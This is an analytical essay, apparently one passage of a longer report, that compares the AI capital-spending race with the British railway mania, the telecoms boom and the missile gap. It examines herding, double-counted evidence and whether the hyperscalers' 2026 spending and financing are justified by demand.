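In the earlier voting example, each of nine independent signals was wrong 30% of the time, but the majority was wrong only about 10% of the time. If nine analysts all repeat one equally accurate model's answer on whether a lab will meet its revenue target, the majority is wrong as often as the model, 30% of the time. An investor who reads the nine agreeing reports may still treat them as nine separate opinions, much as Enke and Zimmermann's participants treated reports that shared a signal. Labs would face the same problem if they all asked the same few models which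 research to pursue or how soon a rival would catch up.

How much this raises the correlation between real forecasts depends on how often analysts and labs defer to a model, which these experiments did not measure, and on how much the models differ. In the version of the trading task where the dealer knew there was news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its signal in 37% of decisions and Llama 3 in 98%. Consulting several models could therefore preserve some variety, as long as they don't share blind spots.

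### From small games to large budgets

A board that commits $10 billion to data centres has far more reason to think carefully than a student guessing about urns for $1. Higher stakes did not reduce double counting in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, but even the better-paid participants earned only about €20 to €25 on average. Boards also have months to decide and staff who can trace a claim to its source. But the finances of an AI deal are much harder to work out than four numbers on a screen, and complexity caused the participants' mistakes. We can't tell from the experiments whether a board would do better or worse.

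The experiments also leave out some of the most likely reasons for boards to copy one another. The participants in the race were anonymous and had no careers to protect, so reputational herding had little chance to appear. In the urn game, everyone knew how reliable each signal was and learned the answer within minutes. AI investors don't know how good their own information is and may wait years to find out, so they could easily rely on others more than the students did.

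Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence about mistakes that people make even when the researcher has removed every other complication. Failing to notice a shared source is one of these mistakes, and investors probably make it too. It is much harder to generalize the size of an effect. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time when they could lose a couple of pounds, but we can't use that rate to estimate how often a lab would cut a month of safety testing to protect a business worth billions.

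## Past technology booms

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the American telecoms boom of the late 1990s both began with a technology that worked and ended in heavy losses for the people who had funded it. In each case, a mistaken belief about demand spread among companies and their investors, and surviving records show roughly where it came from. No one can test how either boom would have gone without that belief, but both cases involve companies risking fortunes rather than students guessing the contents of urns in a laboratory experiment.

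### The railway mania

British railways were a proven business by 1843, with about 2,000 miles in service. The first modern passenger line had opened in 1830. When good harvests and low interest rates revived the economy, promoters proposed hundreds of new lines. Each line needed Parliament's permission because a railway had to be able to force landowners to sell. The mileage Parliament authorised is therefore a fair measure of enthusiasm. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a history of the railway mania by mathematician Andrew Odlyzko.

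| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Investment as a share of GDP | Railway revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 4.5 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 9.8 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 12.7 |

In 1847 Britain's railways spent almost as much as its national government. An older estimate puts railway investment that year slightly lower, at 6.7% of GDP. Railway share prices had peaked two years earlier. An index of established railways that Campbell (2012) compiled for *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* rose by 72% between January 1843 and August 1845. By the end of 1850 it was 27% below its starting point, while shares in other large companies were 13% above theirs. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the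 York and North Midland Railway, which had originally cost £50 and had once reached £120, were worth £20 in late 1849.

Dividends followed a similar path, but later. According to Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, they rose from 4.7% of shareholders' capital in 1843 to 7.0% in 1847, then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. They did not come close to the 1847 peak again over the next twenty years.

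#### What investors believed about traffic

In December 1835 Dionysius Lardner, the author of a popular book on steam engines, advised investors to estimate a new railway's passengers by doubling the number who already travelled by road. In the next edition, six months later, he told them to triple it. In August 1836 he told a scientific meeting in Bristol that the increase was fourfold. Others at the meeting objected that he had too little data, but within a week the directors of a railway on the other side of England had printed the fourfold figure in a report to reassure nervous shareholders. The head of statistics at the Board of Trade, a government department, put it in a book in 1838 and repeated it word for word in 1851, after the crash in railway shares.

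An investor in 1845 could therefore have read the same claim in a company report, a newspaper and an official's book, all based on Lardner's few observations, and mistaken the repetition for independent evidence. Enke and Zimmermann's participants made this kind of mistake with only four numbers on a screen. The railway press made the mistake even easier. More than two dozen railway periodicals were in print in the autumn of 1845, and even the most respected of them sold favourable coverage. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) cites as evidence a lawsuit in which the editor of the *Railway Record* tried to collect £12.50 for an article that a promoter had written about his own line.

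Railway companies had professional forecasters, known as traffic takers. They counted the coaches on a road for two weeks, assumed eight or ten passengers in each, and doubled the total. Their revenue forecasts for the lines of the 1830s had been almost exactly right, largely because several errors cancelled out. But investors thought these forecasts had been far too low. Railway supporters publicised passenger numbers, which on thirteen established lines had reached 230% of the estimates, and said little about revenue, which had only matched the forecasts. (Many of the extra passengers used local stations and probably made short, cheap journeys.) When the traffic takers forecast a 7% return on the new lines, investors treated it as a minimum and hoped for 10%.

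Heavy use of AI does not prove that AI will be profitable, because usage can exceed every forecast even when revenue does not. Treating it as proof resembles the railway boosters' mistake.

Odlyzko attributes the losses to three errors in the forecasts. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs were about 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% lower than predicted. A typical railway line authorised in 1845 expected £11.40 of annual revenue for every £100 of capital, which would have left a profit of about £7. With the three errors, the line would need £150 of capital and earn about £7.40 a year, leaving a profit of £3.70, a return of 2.5%. Fraud made results look better for a while, but it was not the main cause of the losses.

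#### Whether investors could have known

Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake by the middle of 1846. Supporters of the boom were talking about spending that would have brought the total capital in railways to around £400 million by 1850. A 10% return on that sum is £40 million a year, and railways would have needed at least £60 million in revenue to earn that after running costs. Their revenue was £6 million in 1845, so it would have had to grow tenfold in about six years. It would then have been more than a tenth of the whole economy and as much as the government collected in taxes. Actual railway revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

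Each line's forecast could look reasonable by itself, since a single railway could double the traffic on its route. The forecasts were impossible only in total, and hardly anyone added them up. Investors didn't have GDP statistics, which excuses them a little, but they knew the size of the tax bill and could have compared the total with that.

The railway mania had powerful critics, including *The Times*, *The Economist* and James Morrison, a rich merchant and member of Parliament. They warned that railways would drain capital from the rest of the economy. None of them denied that the lines would be profitable, and Morrison worried that the profits would be too high. An investor could easily have taken such a warning as a reason to buy. Warnings that AI will replace millions of workers may have the same effect, because they also imply that employers will pay a lot for it.

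Campbell is more sympathetic to the investors. He compared railway shares with other shares in each of 417 weeks. The railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but the difference disappeared once he allowed for how much their dividends grew over the next few years. Investors predicted the near future well but little beyond it, and he thinks the later problems were hard to foresee. His test shows that they priced railways consistently with other companies, given their expectations, but not that they had good grounds for those expectations. The main comparison also leaves out the newly founded railways, where hopes were wildest.

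The people running the railways seem to have shared the mistake. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found from extensive investor records that few investors were naive. Railway insiders invested substantial amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. If the insiders had known the truth and exploited other investors' ignorance, they should have done better.

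Investors also had a recent reason to distrust sceptics. Critics had made the same kind of objections to an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, and its early speculation had collapsed. But the lines made money once they were running, as Odlyzko recounts in *This time is different* (2010). He estimates that this boom was as large, relative to the economy, as a $2 trillion investment would be in the United States. People who had ignored the warnings and held on through several difficult years had done well, and they expected to do well again.

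#### Why the companies kept building

Parliament authorised more railway track in 1846 than in any other year, although share prices had been falling since the previous August. Campbell and Turner explain this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by expanding, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if none expanded. A belief about traffic does not fully explain the 1846 authorisations.

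In 1843, rail passengers from London to Southampton had to use the London and South Western Railway for all 80 miles. By 1850 they could take the rival Great Western for the first 56 miles and use the London and South Western only for the last 32. A rival could take most of the fare by building only a short connection. A company that expected this could build the connection itself, even at a loss, to keep a competitor from doing so.

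To see how common such threats were, Campbell and Turner calculated the shortest route between every pair of stations in the railway timetables of 1843 and 1850. They then removed one stretch of line at a time and checked whether passengers could still make the journey. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no substitute, but by 1850 only 18% of those same stretches still lacked one. The companies that expanded the most were those that would have been most exposed to competition had they not expanded. In 1850, companies with larger networks earned higher returns on their capital.

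This is good evidence of strategic response, though the comparison of returns covers only 17 companies, and the large ones may have started with the best routes. It also suggests that the shared belief about traffic persuaded the public to invest, and that rivalry gave managers a reason to continue after share prices began to fall.

For a time, Britain had a Railway Board that could have restrained this rivalry. It reviewed the proposals together during 1844 and wanted Parliament to ration them. Parliament ignored about a third of its recommendations, and the government disbanded it in July 1845. By that November, promoters were planning an estimated 1,263 new railways. Enthusiasm was already rising before the Board closed, so its closure does not fully explain the rush, but afterwards Parliament was more likely to judge each line in isolation.

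### Internet traffic and the 100-day claim

The telecoms boom has a clearer example of a single false number. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It attributed the estimate to UUNET, a company that ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance networks that carry traffic between smaller ones) and belonged to the telecoms group WorldCom. Odlyzko reported in a message to NANOG, an association of network engineers, that the department had cited a paper by the software company Inktomi, which had cited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), the department's report also gave the figure elsewhere and attributed it to a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. Readers could easily have thought these were two independent estimates.

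Odlyzko explained in *off-topic* (2010), another message to the engineers, that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had usually been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not the traffic on it. People came to treat their statements about how fast one company was building as evidence of how fast worldwide demand was growing.

Traffic was in fact doubling about once a year, which Odlyzko, then a researcher at the telecoms company AT&T, called unprecedented in *Internet growth*. The difference between the two rates is enormous:

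| Time | Growth if traffic doubles every year | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 13 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 160 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | 2,000 times |

A company that believed the claim and planned its network three years ahead would have prepared for about 250 times too much traffic.

The claim spread widely among people who should have been able to check it. *Business Week* printed a version in October 2000. Reed Hundt, who had recently chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's US regulator, wrote in a book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko quotes both in his slides *Internet growth myths* and remarks that nobody ever produced hard data to support them. The correct rate was made public by 1998 and again in 2000, but few people took notice, according to Techdirt's *The Internet Was Never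 Growing So Fast*.

Telecom companies built far more network capacity than they could use. Odlyzko later estimated that unnecessary networks cost $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. His railway history gives a separate estimate of around $100 billion for new long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States. Traffic would eventually catch up, but how soon depended on its actual growth rate. If a network has sixteen times the capacity it needs, traffic will fill it in 400 days if it doubles every 100 days, but in four years if it doubles every year, and the company has to pay its lenders throughout.

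#### How one number could move rivals

Anyone who had never measured internet traffic could reasonably have believed the Department of Commerce's figure for its growth. Most investors probably started from this same bad public evidence and mistook repetitions of it for confirmation. This also fits the slow correction, since a credible report of the true growth rate should have broken a rational cascade quickly.

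The behavior of rival network operators is harder to explain, because they could see their own traffic. Suppose an operator's traffic doubled in a year while its managers believed that total internet traffic had grown thirteenfold. They might have concluded that the claim was wrong, or that they were rapidly losing customers to UUNET and needed to build faster. In the second case, accurate private information would have made the race worse, because the managers compared it with a false public number. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it compared its accurate internal test results with a competitor's inflated benchmark score.

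It is less certain how many budgets the claim determined. Odlyzko asked engineers in 2010 what they remembered, and reported in a summary for NANOG that there had been many different perspectives on what was happening. Some operators may have built for ordinary competitive reasons and repeated the number because it helped them raise money. The telecoms boom is still the best-documented case of one false belief reaching competitors, investors and regulators at once, but the documents are much better evidence of who repeated the claim than of who acted on it.

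### Booms that did not end in a crash

Both of these cases are famous because they ended badly, and a study of famous crashes will always find that booms lead to crashes. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) avoided this problem by choosing its cases before looking at how they ended. It included all 40 cases since 1928 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices then fell by 40% or more within two years.

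"Bubbles for Fama" examines 40 steep rises in industries' share prices, 19 of which were not followed by a crash within two years. Health companies' shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by another 65% a year for three years. On average, an investor who bought after one of the 40 price rises did about as well as the market over the next two years. Eugene Fama, the economist in the paper's title, had argued from this kind of result that nobody can identify a bubble in advance.

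Greenwood and his colleagues think he is only partly right, because the risk of a crash does rise with the size of the boom:

| Return above the market over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Some other signs helped to distinguish the booms that crashed from those that lasted. In the booms that crashed, prices had become more volatile and had accelerated, companies had issued more shares, and new firms had outperformed old ones. Sales growth did not help to predict a crash in the American data. Even investors who correctly predicted a crash would have found it hard to profit, because prices in the 21 industries that crashed rose by another 30% on average before they peaked.

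The sample of forty cases is small, and the cases are not fully independent, since four are parts of the late-1990s technology boom counted as separate industries. The researchers found similar patterns in other countries, which makes the result more believable. However, the result does not show whether investors copied one another.

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch look for the conditions that lead to a bubble in a new technology. They compare technologies that had bubbles with similar ones that did not, starting from a list of 58 (their publisher gives the number as 88, over 150 years). The four conditions they consider most important are great uncertainty about the technology, inexperienced investors who are paying attention, publicly traded companies that do little besides that technology, and a good story about the future.

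During the radio boom, shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. During the internet boom, the toy seller eToys was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. Its chief executive said it was losing money fast "on purpose, to build our brand". That plan made sense only if customers would stay with the first shop they tried, much as the AI race is worth winning only if customers can't easily switch.

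AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Who will profit is very uncertain, and the story is very exciting. But anyone who buys shares in Alphabet or Microsoft also buys a large, profitable business in advertising or office software, which should limit both the size of any bubble and the damage if it bursts. Nvidia is closer to a pure bet on AI. The conditions are more useful for judging which parts of the industry are vulnerable than for predicting a crash.

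A bubble can also benefit people who didn't invest in it. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that innovation is usually underfunded because inventors capture only a small part of its benefits, and that manias may make up for this even though the last investors to join do badly. Britain eventually had about 24,000 miles of railway, roughly what the enthusiasts of 1845 had imagined, but it took until the 1920s, and many of them were ruined because they had expected it sooner.

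### The missile gap

A race can also start from a shared mistake about a rival. In late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite, the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have 100 such missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force predicted 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the first American missile was ready before either. Politicians and the press nevertheless spent years discussing a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and two presidents had to form policy around it.

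During the missile gap scare, U.S. intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of Soviet missile strength. A 1968 CIA talking paper attributes the scare mainly to the effect of Soviet successes on analysts, policymakers and the public. It adds that people compared what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States had planned, which made the American position look worse than it was. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, made the highest forecasts. British analysts made better estimates from much the same intelligence, so the evidence alone does not explain the error.

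Better aerial and satellite photographs eventually corrected the overestimate of enemy missiles. Labs have no comparable way to observe the models their competitors keep in-house, and they too tend to compare their own known schedule with a guess about someone else's. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that overestimates its competitors gives up safety for no reason. The analogy is limited because a government that underestimates an enemy's missiles risks far more than a company that underestimates a competitor's next release. A cautious government might therefore sensibly plan for the high estimate even if it doubts it.

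### Whether the booms cost safety

The railway mania should be a good case for checking whether booms shorten the time for safety work, because badly built railways can kill people, but the evidence is thin. Odlyzko reports that safety was a common worry in the 1840s and that many people called for better management, but also that rail travel was much safer than travelling by stagecoach. Neither fact shows whether the boom made railways more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

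Construction costs are weak evidence about whether the mania made railways less safe. The average for the whole network was £35,700 a mile in 1844 and £35,200 in 1850, so companies do not seem to have saved much money by building to a lower standard. But the average includes the older lines, and a rushed railway can be both expensive and unsafe. The best test would compare accidents on lines that Parliament authorised during the mania with accidents on earlier lines that carried similar traffic, but none of these histories does this. The Railway Board's closure isn't evidence that safety declined, because the Board's job during the boom was to plan the network.

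The telecoms boom is even less informative about safety, since unused cables put only lenders' money at risk. Past booms are therefore much better evidence that shared optimism can bring in huge sums and speed up construction than that it leads companies to give up safety for speed. Evidence that AI companies make that trade has to come from AI companies.

### How AI differs

The railways and the fibre remained useful even though investors had misjudged demand for them. A railway line that opened ten years too early could still carry passengers when demand arrived, and a cable could still carry traffic, although the equipment at each end needed replacing. AI chips lose their value sooner. If demand takes four years to catch up, a chip with a five-year life has already lost most of its value. A crash in AI would therefore leave a smaller share of useful assets than the railway mania did, and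 most of the benefit would go to whoever could use the cheap chips straight away, which might well be the surviving labs.

The booms are also funded differently. Individuals, most of them new to shares, paid for almost all of Britain's railways. They paid in instalments, which *Railway Mania*, a short online history, describes as a form of borrowing that made the boom worse. An investor who had paid the first £10 of a £100 share doubled her money if the price rose by £10, but she still owed the company £90. When the company called for the rest, she had to pay it even if the shares had collapsed. Hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction out of the profits of older businesses, so they are less likely to be ruined by disappointing revenue and are under less pressure to stop. Lenders and smaller AI companies that rely on new funding are more like the railway shareholders.

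The instalments help to explain why railway investment kept growing for two years after share prices peaked. Companies also chose to finish half-built lines and earn a little from them rather than abandon them and earn nothing. Even in 1850, with shareholders in despair, they spent more than in any year before 1845. AI companies could probably stop sooner, because part of a data centre can start work before the rest is finished, while a half-built railway is often of little use. But the railways suggest that a fall in share prices might not quickly slow a capability race.

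Investors can lose money on a technology even when its revenue is growing fast. The railways had paying customers, and their revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but investors still lost heavily because the capital invested had grown 2.8 times. Telecoms companies went bankrupt while internet traffic was doubling every year. Existing revenue is the favourite comparison of AI's supporters, since AI companies already have paying customers and fast-growing sales. Strong growth shows that a technology is useful, which was never in doubt for railways or the internet. To judge whether the investment will pay off, someone has to add up the revenue that all the companies need at the same time and ask whether their customers could ever spend that much, which almost nobody did in 1846.

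## Capital spending, financing and valuations since 2023

Hardly any railway investor added up what all the new lines would have to earn. The equivalent sum is easier to do for AI because hyperscalers publish their spending every quarter. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to calculations from their results in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent about $250 billion in the whole of 2024.

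### Plans for 2026

All four companies tell investors how much they expect to spend in the calendar year. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures in billions of dollars, except for Microsoft's growth rate, which is calculated from his totals.

| Company | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
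| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 30% | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 84% | at least 640 | 720–740 |

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But AI accounts for most of the rapid growth in spending. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024 (Reuters, 2025, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*) and plans to spend nearly four times as much in 2026.

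Microsoft was the only one of the four companies to lower its spending plan in October, cutting it by $5 billion. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that it had forecast more than $50 billion of spending for the quarter. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so the cut is weak evidence that Microsoft wanted to spend less. The four companies have also told investors to expect higher spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars that year unless the industry deliberately slows down.

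### From cash flow to debt

Until recently the four hyperscalers could pay for this spending out of their older businesses. Their combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

Free cash flow changed most at Amazon, falling from $47.7 billion in the year to September 2024 to $11.2 billion in calendar 2025. For the year to September 2026, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion. Operating cash flow rose 29% that year to $168 billion, but spending grew faster.

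Alphabet spent 121% of its third-quarter operating cash flow on property and equipment, leaving it $9.1 billion short, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). It would have roughly broken even without a $5.2 billion European fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory, probably mostly AI chip systems for sale. Alphabet raised far more than the shortfall, selling $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back none of its own stock. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative, by $2.1 billion, and the company plans a new class of non-voting shares, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

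Capital expenditure also leaves out much of what the companies have promised to pay. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, including for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). It had another $130 billion of leases on data centres and energy that had not yet begun. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Its partners supply the other 80%, or about $33 billion, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Such obligations would make it hard for a company to stop spending quickly, even if its managers lost faith in the investment.

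Smaller companies depend more on private credit, which is lending by specialised funds that negotiate directly with the borrower. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin, that such loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from less than 1% of all private credit to nearly 8%. They expect between $300 billion and $600 billion by 2030. They count cloud computing and "big data" firms as AI companies, so part of the lending probably has little to do with frontier AI.

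According to the same bulletin, funds lend to AI companies at 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate and to other borrowers at 6.1, so they apparently consider AI loans about as risky as any others. Share prices, however, imply that AI companies will earn extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders underestimate the risk or the shareholders overestimate the profits.

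An average interest rate on loans to AI companies and very high AI share prices can both be reasonable. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt and a 90% chance of succeeding. A lender gets the same interest whether success doubles the company's value or multiplies it by ten, but a shareholder gains far more in the second case. The loans also go mostly to private firms, while the share prices are those of large listed ones. The comparison is better evidence that lenders do not expect AI companies to be unusually safe, which is a more modest optimism than the stock market's.

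### How one forecast becomes several commitments

Alphabet's accounts contain a small, well-documented case of circular financing. Google owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a joint venture that has a $16.8 billion contract to buy from Google. The contract is included in Google's backlog, the value of what customers have ordered but Google has yet to deliver. Google will need hardware to fill the order, so it has a reason to place orders with its own suppliers, which may then expand their factories.

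An investor could now count four signs that AI will be profitable: an investment in a new AI company, a large customer order, a growing backlog at Google and rising orders at a chip factory. All four depend on one forecast, that Crux will eventually find enough business to cover a $16.8 billion bill, so they are not separate judgements by several firms and will all be wrong if the forecast is. Crux's other owners provide some further evidence because they are risking their own money, but that evidence is perhaps weaker than it seems if they joined because Google did.

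Guarantees can also make one company's confidence in AI look like another's. Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion to back other companies' data centres and power equipment if, for example, a tenant stops paying rent. A bank that lends to such a data centre can rely on Alphabet's ability to pay without having an opinion about AI, so its loan should hardly count as separate evidence of confidence in the technology.

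Circular deals can also inflate profits. When a lab sells shares at a higher price, its earlier investors revalue the stakes they already hold. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $62.6 billion of net income, including a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. None of the gain was cash, and Amazon had a free cash outflow of $7.6 billion over the twelve months to June. A higher valuation also lets Anthropic raise more money and buy more computing, some of it from Amazon's cloud. Falling valuations reduce investors' profits in the same way. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter.

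The Crux contract is only 3% of Alphabet's $568 billion backlog, and a company that invests in a customer may still have picked a good one. Concentration is the larger problem. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake, accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. These orders are binding, but OpenAI can pay for them only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep funding it, so a backlog like this partly reflects other investors' optimism.

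### Whether demand justifies the spending

The strongest evidence that the spending is not just a bubble is customer demand. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rose 48% to $33.2 billion, and revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS) rose 39% to $46 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, as saying "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that Amazon installs about one AI chip every 14 seconds and that customers take up the new capacity almost as fast.

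The revenue is real, even though executives have every reason to talk up demand, and Alphabet's passes a rough test. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simplified condition in which $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years needs about $40 billion of revenue a year. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the four quarters to June 2026 was $132 billion, so it would need about $53 billion a year. Google Cloud's annualized revenue is now about $62 billion higher than it was twelve months earlier. The test favors Alphabet by treating some one-time sales of chip systems as recurring revenue, but it also counts the cost of equipment that serves Google's search engine and YouTube without counting their revenue.

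The revenue required is harder to reach for the industry as a whole. At the same rate, the $730 billion the four companies expect to spend in 2026 would require about $290 billion of additional revenue a year. The three clouds' combined annualized revenue is about $157 billion higher than a year ago. Attributing all of Meta's advertising growth to AI would add another $52 billion. A further trillion dollars of spending in 2027 would require an additional $400 billion of revenue a year.

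Jassy expects AWS to grow by at least 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If all three cloud businesses grew that fast, they would add about $420 billion of annual revenue in two years. That would cover the equipment they and Meta buy in 2026, but not what they buy in 2027 as well. To justify both years' spending, cloud revenue would have to grow to about two and a half times its present $440 billion a year. That is a large increase for businesses of this size, but much smaller than the tenfold increase that Britain's railways needed in 1846. The target would be lower if buildings and servers lasted longer than five years, and harder to reach if computing prices fell.

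Who the customers are matters as much as the total. The companies Amazon listed in October as signing new AWS agreements include OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta, a hyperscaler with its own data centres. A hospital that pays for AI because it saves staff time is evidence that AI is useful, but a lab that rents chips to keep up with another lab shows only that it expects to earn money later or fears falling behind. Labs buy computing for both their customers and their research, and cloud revenue doesn't separate the two. Rapid cloud growth could therefore be a result of the race as well as a justification for it.

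Orders seem to influence spending plans, though less than one might expect. Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth* reported that Google's backlog nearly doubled in one quarter early in 2026, to more than $460 billion. At the same time, Alphabet raised the midpoint of its spending plan for the year by only about 3%. It may have been unable to get more chips and power so soon, or it may have planned for the orders before they arrived. In July it raised the plan by another 8%. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors, puts the AWS backlog at $578 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

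Warnings about the boom mostly concern what happens if this growth stops. The BIS has modelled the build-out as a contest in which firms invest too much even when they value AI correctly. Aldasoro and colleagues add that after past investment booms ended, economic growth was on average more than one percentage point lower than during the boom. They called the risk to the wider economy moderate because AI investment in mid-2025 was about 1% of American GDP, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the 1990s. If American AI investment has since grown as fast as the four hyperscalers' spending, it is now about as large as that rise.

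### Looking for herding

The hyperscalers' capital spending has risen together, but this alone is very weak evidence of copying, because any two series that rise every quarter will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. Changes to spending plans are more informative. Between January and October 2026, the midpoint of the spending plan rose by 10% at Amazon, 11% at Alphabet and 12% at Meta. These increases are similar enough to suggest a common influence, which could be each other's announcements, growing demand, or a rise in the price of a component that all three buy.

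It is hard to tell from the timing of announcements whether companies are copying each other's spending. On October 21, Meta raised the bottom of its capital spending range by $5 billion. Alphabet and Amazon left theirs unchanged when they reported a week later, and Microsoft lowered its plan, so no company followed another that month. But companies set their budgets long before they announce them, so a reaction to a rival might appear only two or three quarters later, when many other things would have changed.

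#### The risk of building too little

The reasons executives give point to rivalry more than to learning from others. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of investing too little was higher. Jassy called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" in October 2026 and said Amazon must invest to stay in the lead.

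A company that believes this can build without being optimistic. Suppose that unneeded data centres would cost it $20 billion, because it could fill them a year or two late, while a shortage would lose it customers worth $60 billion. If p is the chance that demand will be high, building is worthwhile when

p × 60 > (1 − p) × 20

or whenever p exceeds 25%. The company would build even if it thought there was a 70% chance of disappointment.

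The $20 billion figure in this calculation is doubtful because it assumes that the company can fill its spare capacity later. That is plausible if only one company has built too much. If all four have, they will compete for the same customers with the same ageing chips, and each could lose far more. Correlated beliefs can cause these losses even if no one overrates AI, because each board may assume that if it over-invests, the others will not have done the same.

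The executives also give different reasons for building. Fitzgerald counted mentions of "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, in the companies' calls with investors and found none in Amazon's or Alphabet's October calls. Meta (2026), by contrast, opened its results with Zuckerberg's aim of "personal superintelligence for everyone". These remarks are addressed to investors and may not reflect what the companies believe. Still, they offer little evidence that all four companies based their budgets on a shared forecast of AI's abilities.

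#### Doubters and abstainers

Many investors doubted the boom while they took part in it. In October 2025, 54% of the fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey said AI shares were in a bubble. A month later, for the first time in about twenty years, more of them thought companies were investing too much than too little. Yet they kept only 3.7% of their assets in cash, an unusually small share. This resembles Abreu and Brunnermeier's informed investors, who stay in a market they consider overpriced, but it fits reputational herding just as well. Some of the doubters may also have held mostly non-AI shares. A large minority saw no bubble, so beliefs about payoffs were far from uniform even before hyperscalers' spending nearly doubled.

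Apple is the usual example of a large company that stayed out of the spending race. Its capital expenditure was about $13 billion in the financial year to September 2025, roughly a tenth of Amazon's for calendar 2025. Apple could have afforded more, but it sells no cloud computing and so had no cloud customers to lose to a better-equipped rival. In January 2026 it arranged to use Google's Gemini models for Siri. Apple seems to have believed that AI would be useful, but not that it had to own the data centres.

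That is roughly what strategic response predicts, because the companies that expanded were the ones with the most to lose from a rival's expansion. A strong information cascade should have drawn Apple in as well, since its managers could see everything that Amazon's and Microsoft's managers could. But one company is weak evidence, and Apple might have judged that it was bad at building AI.

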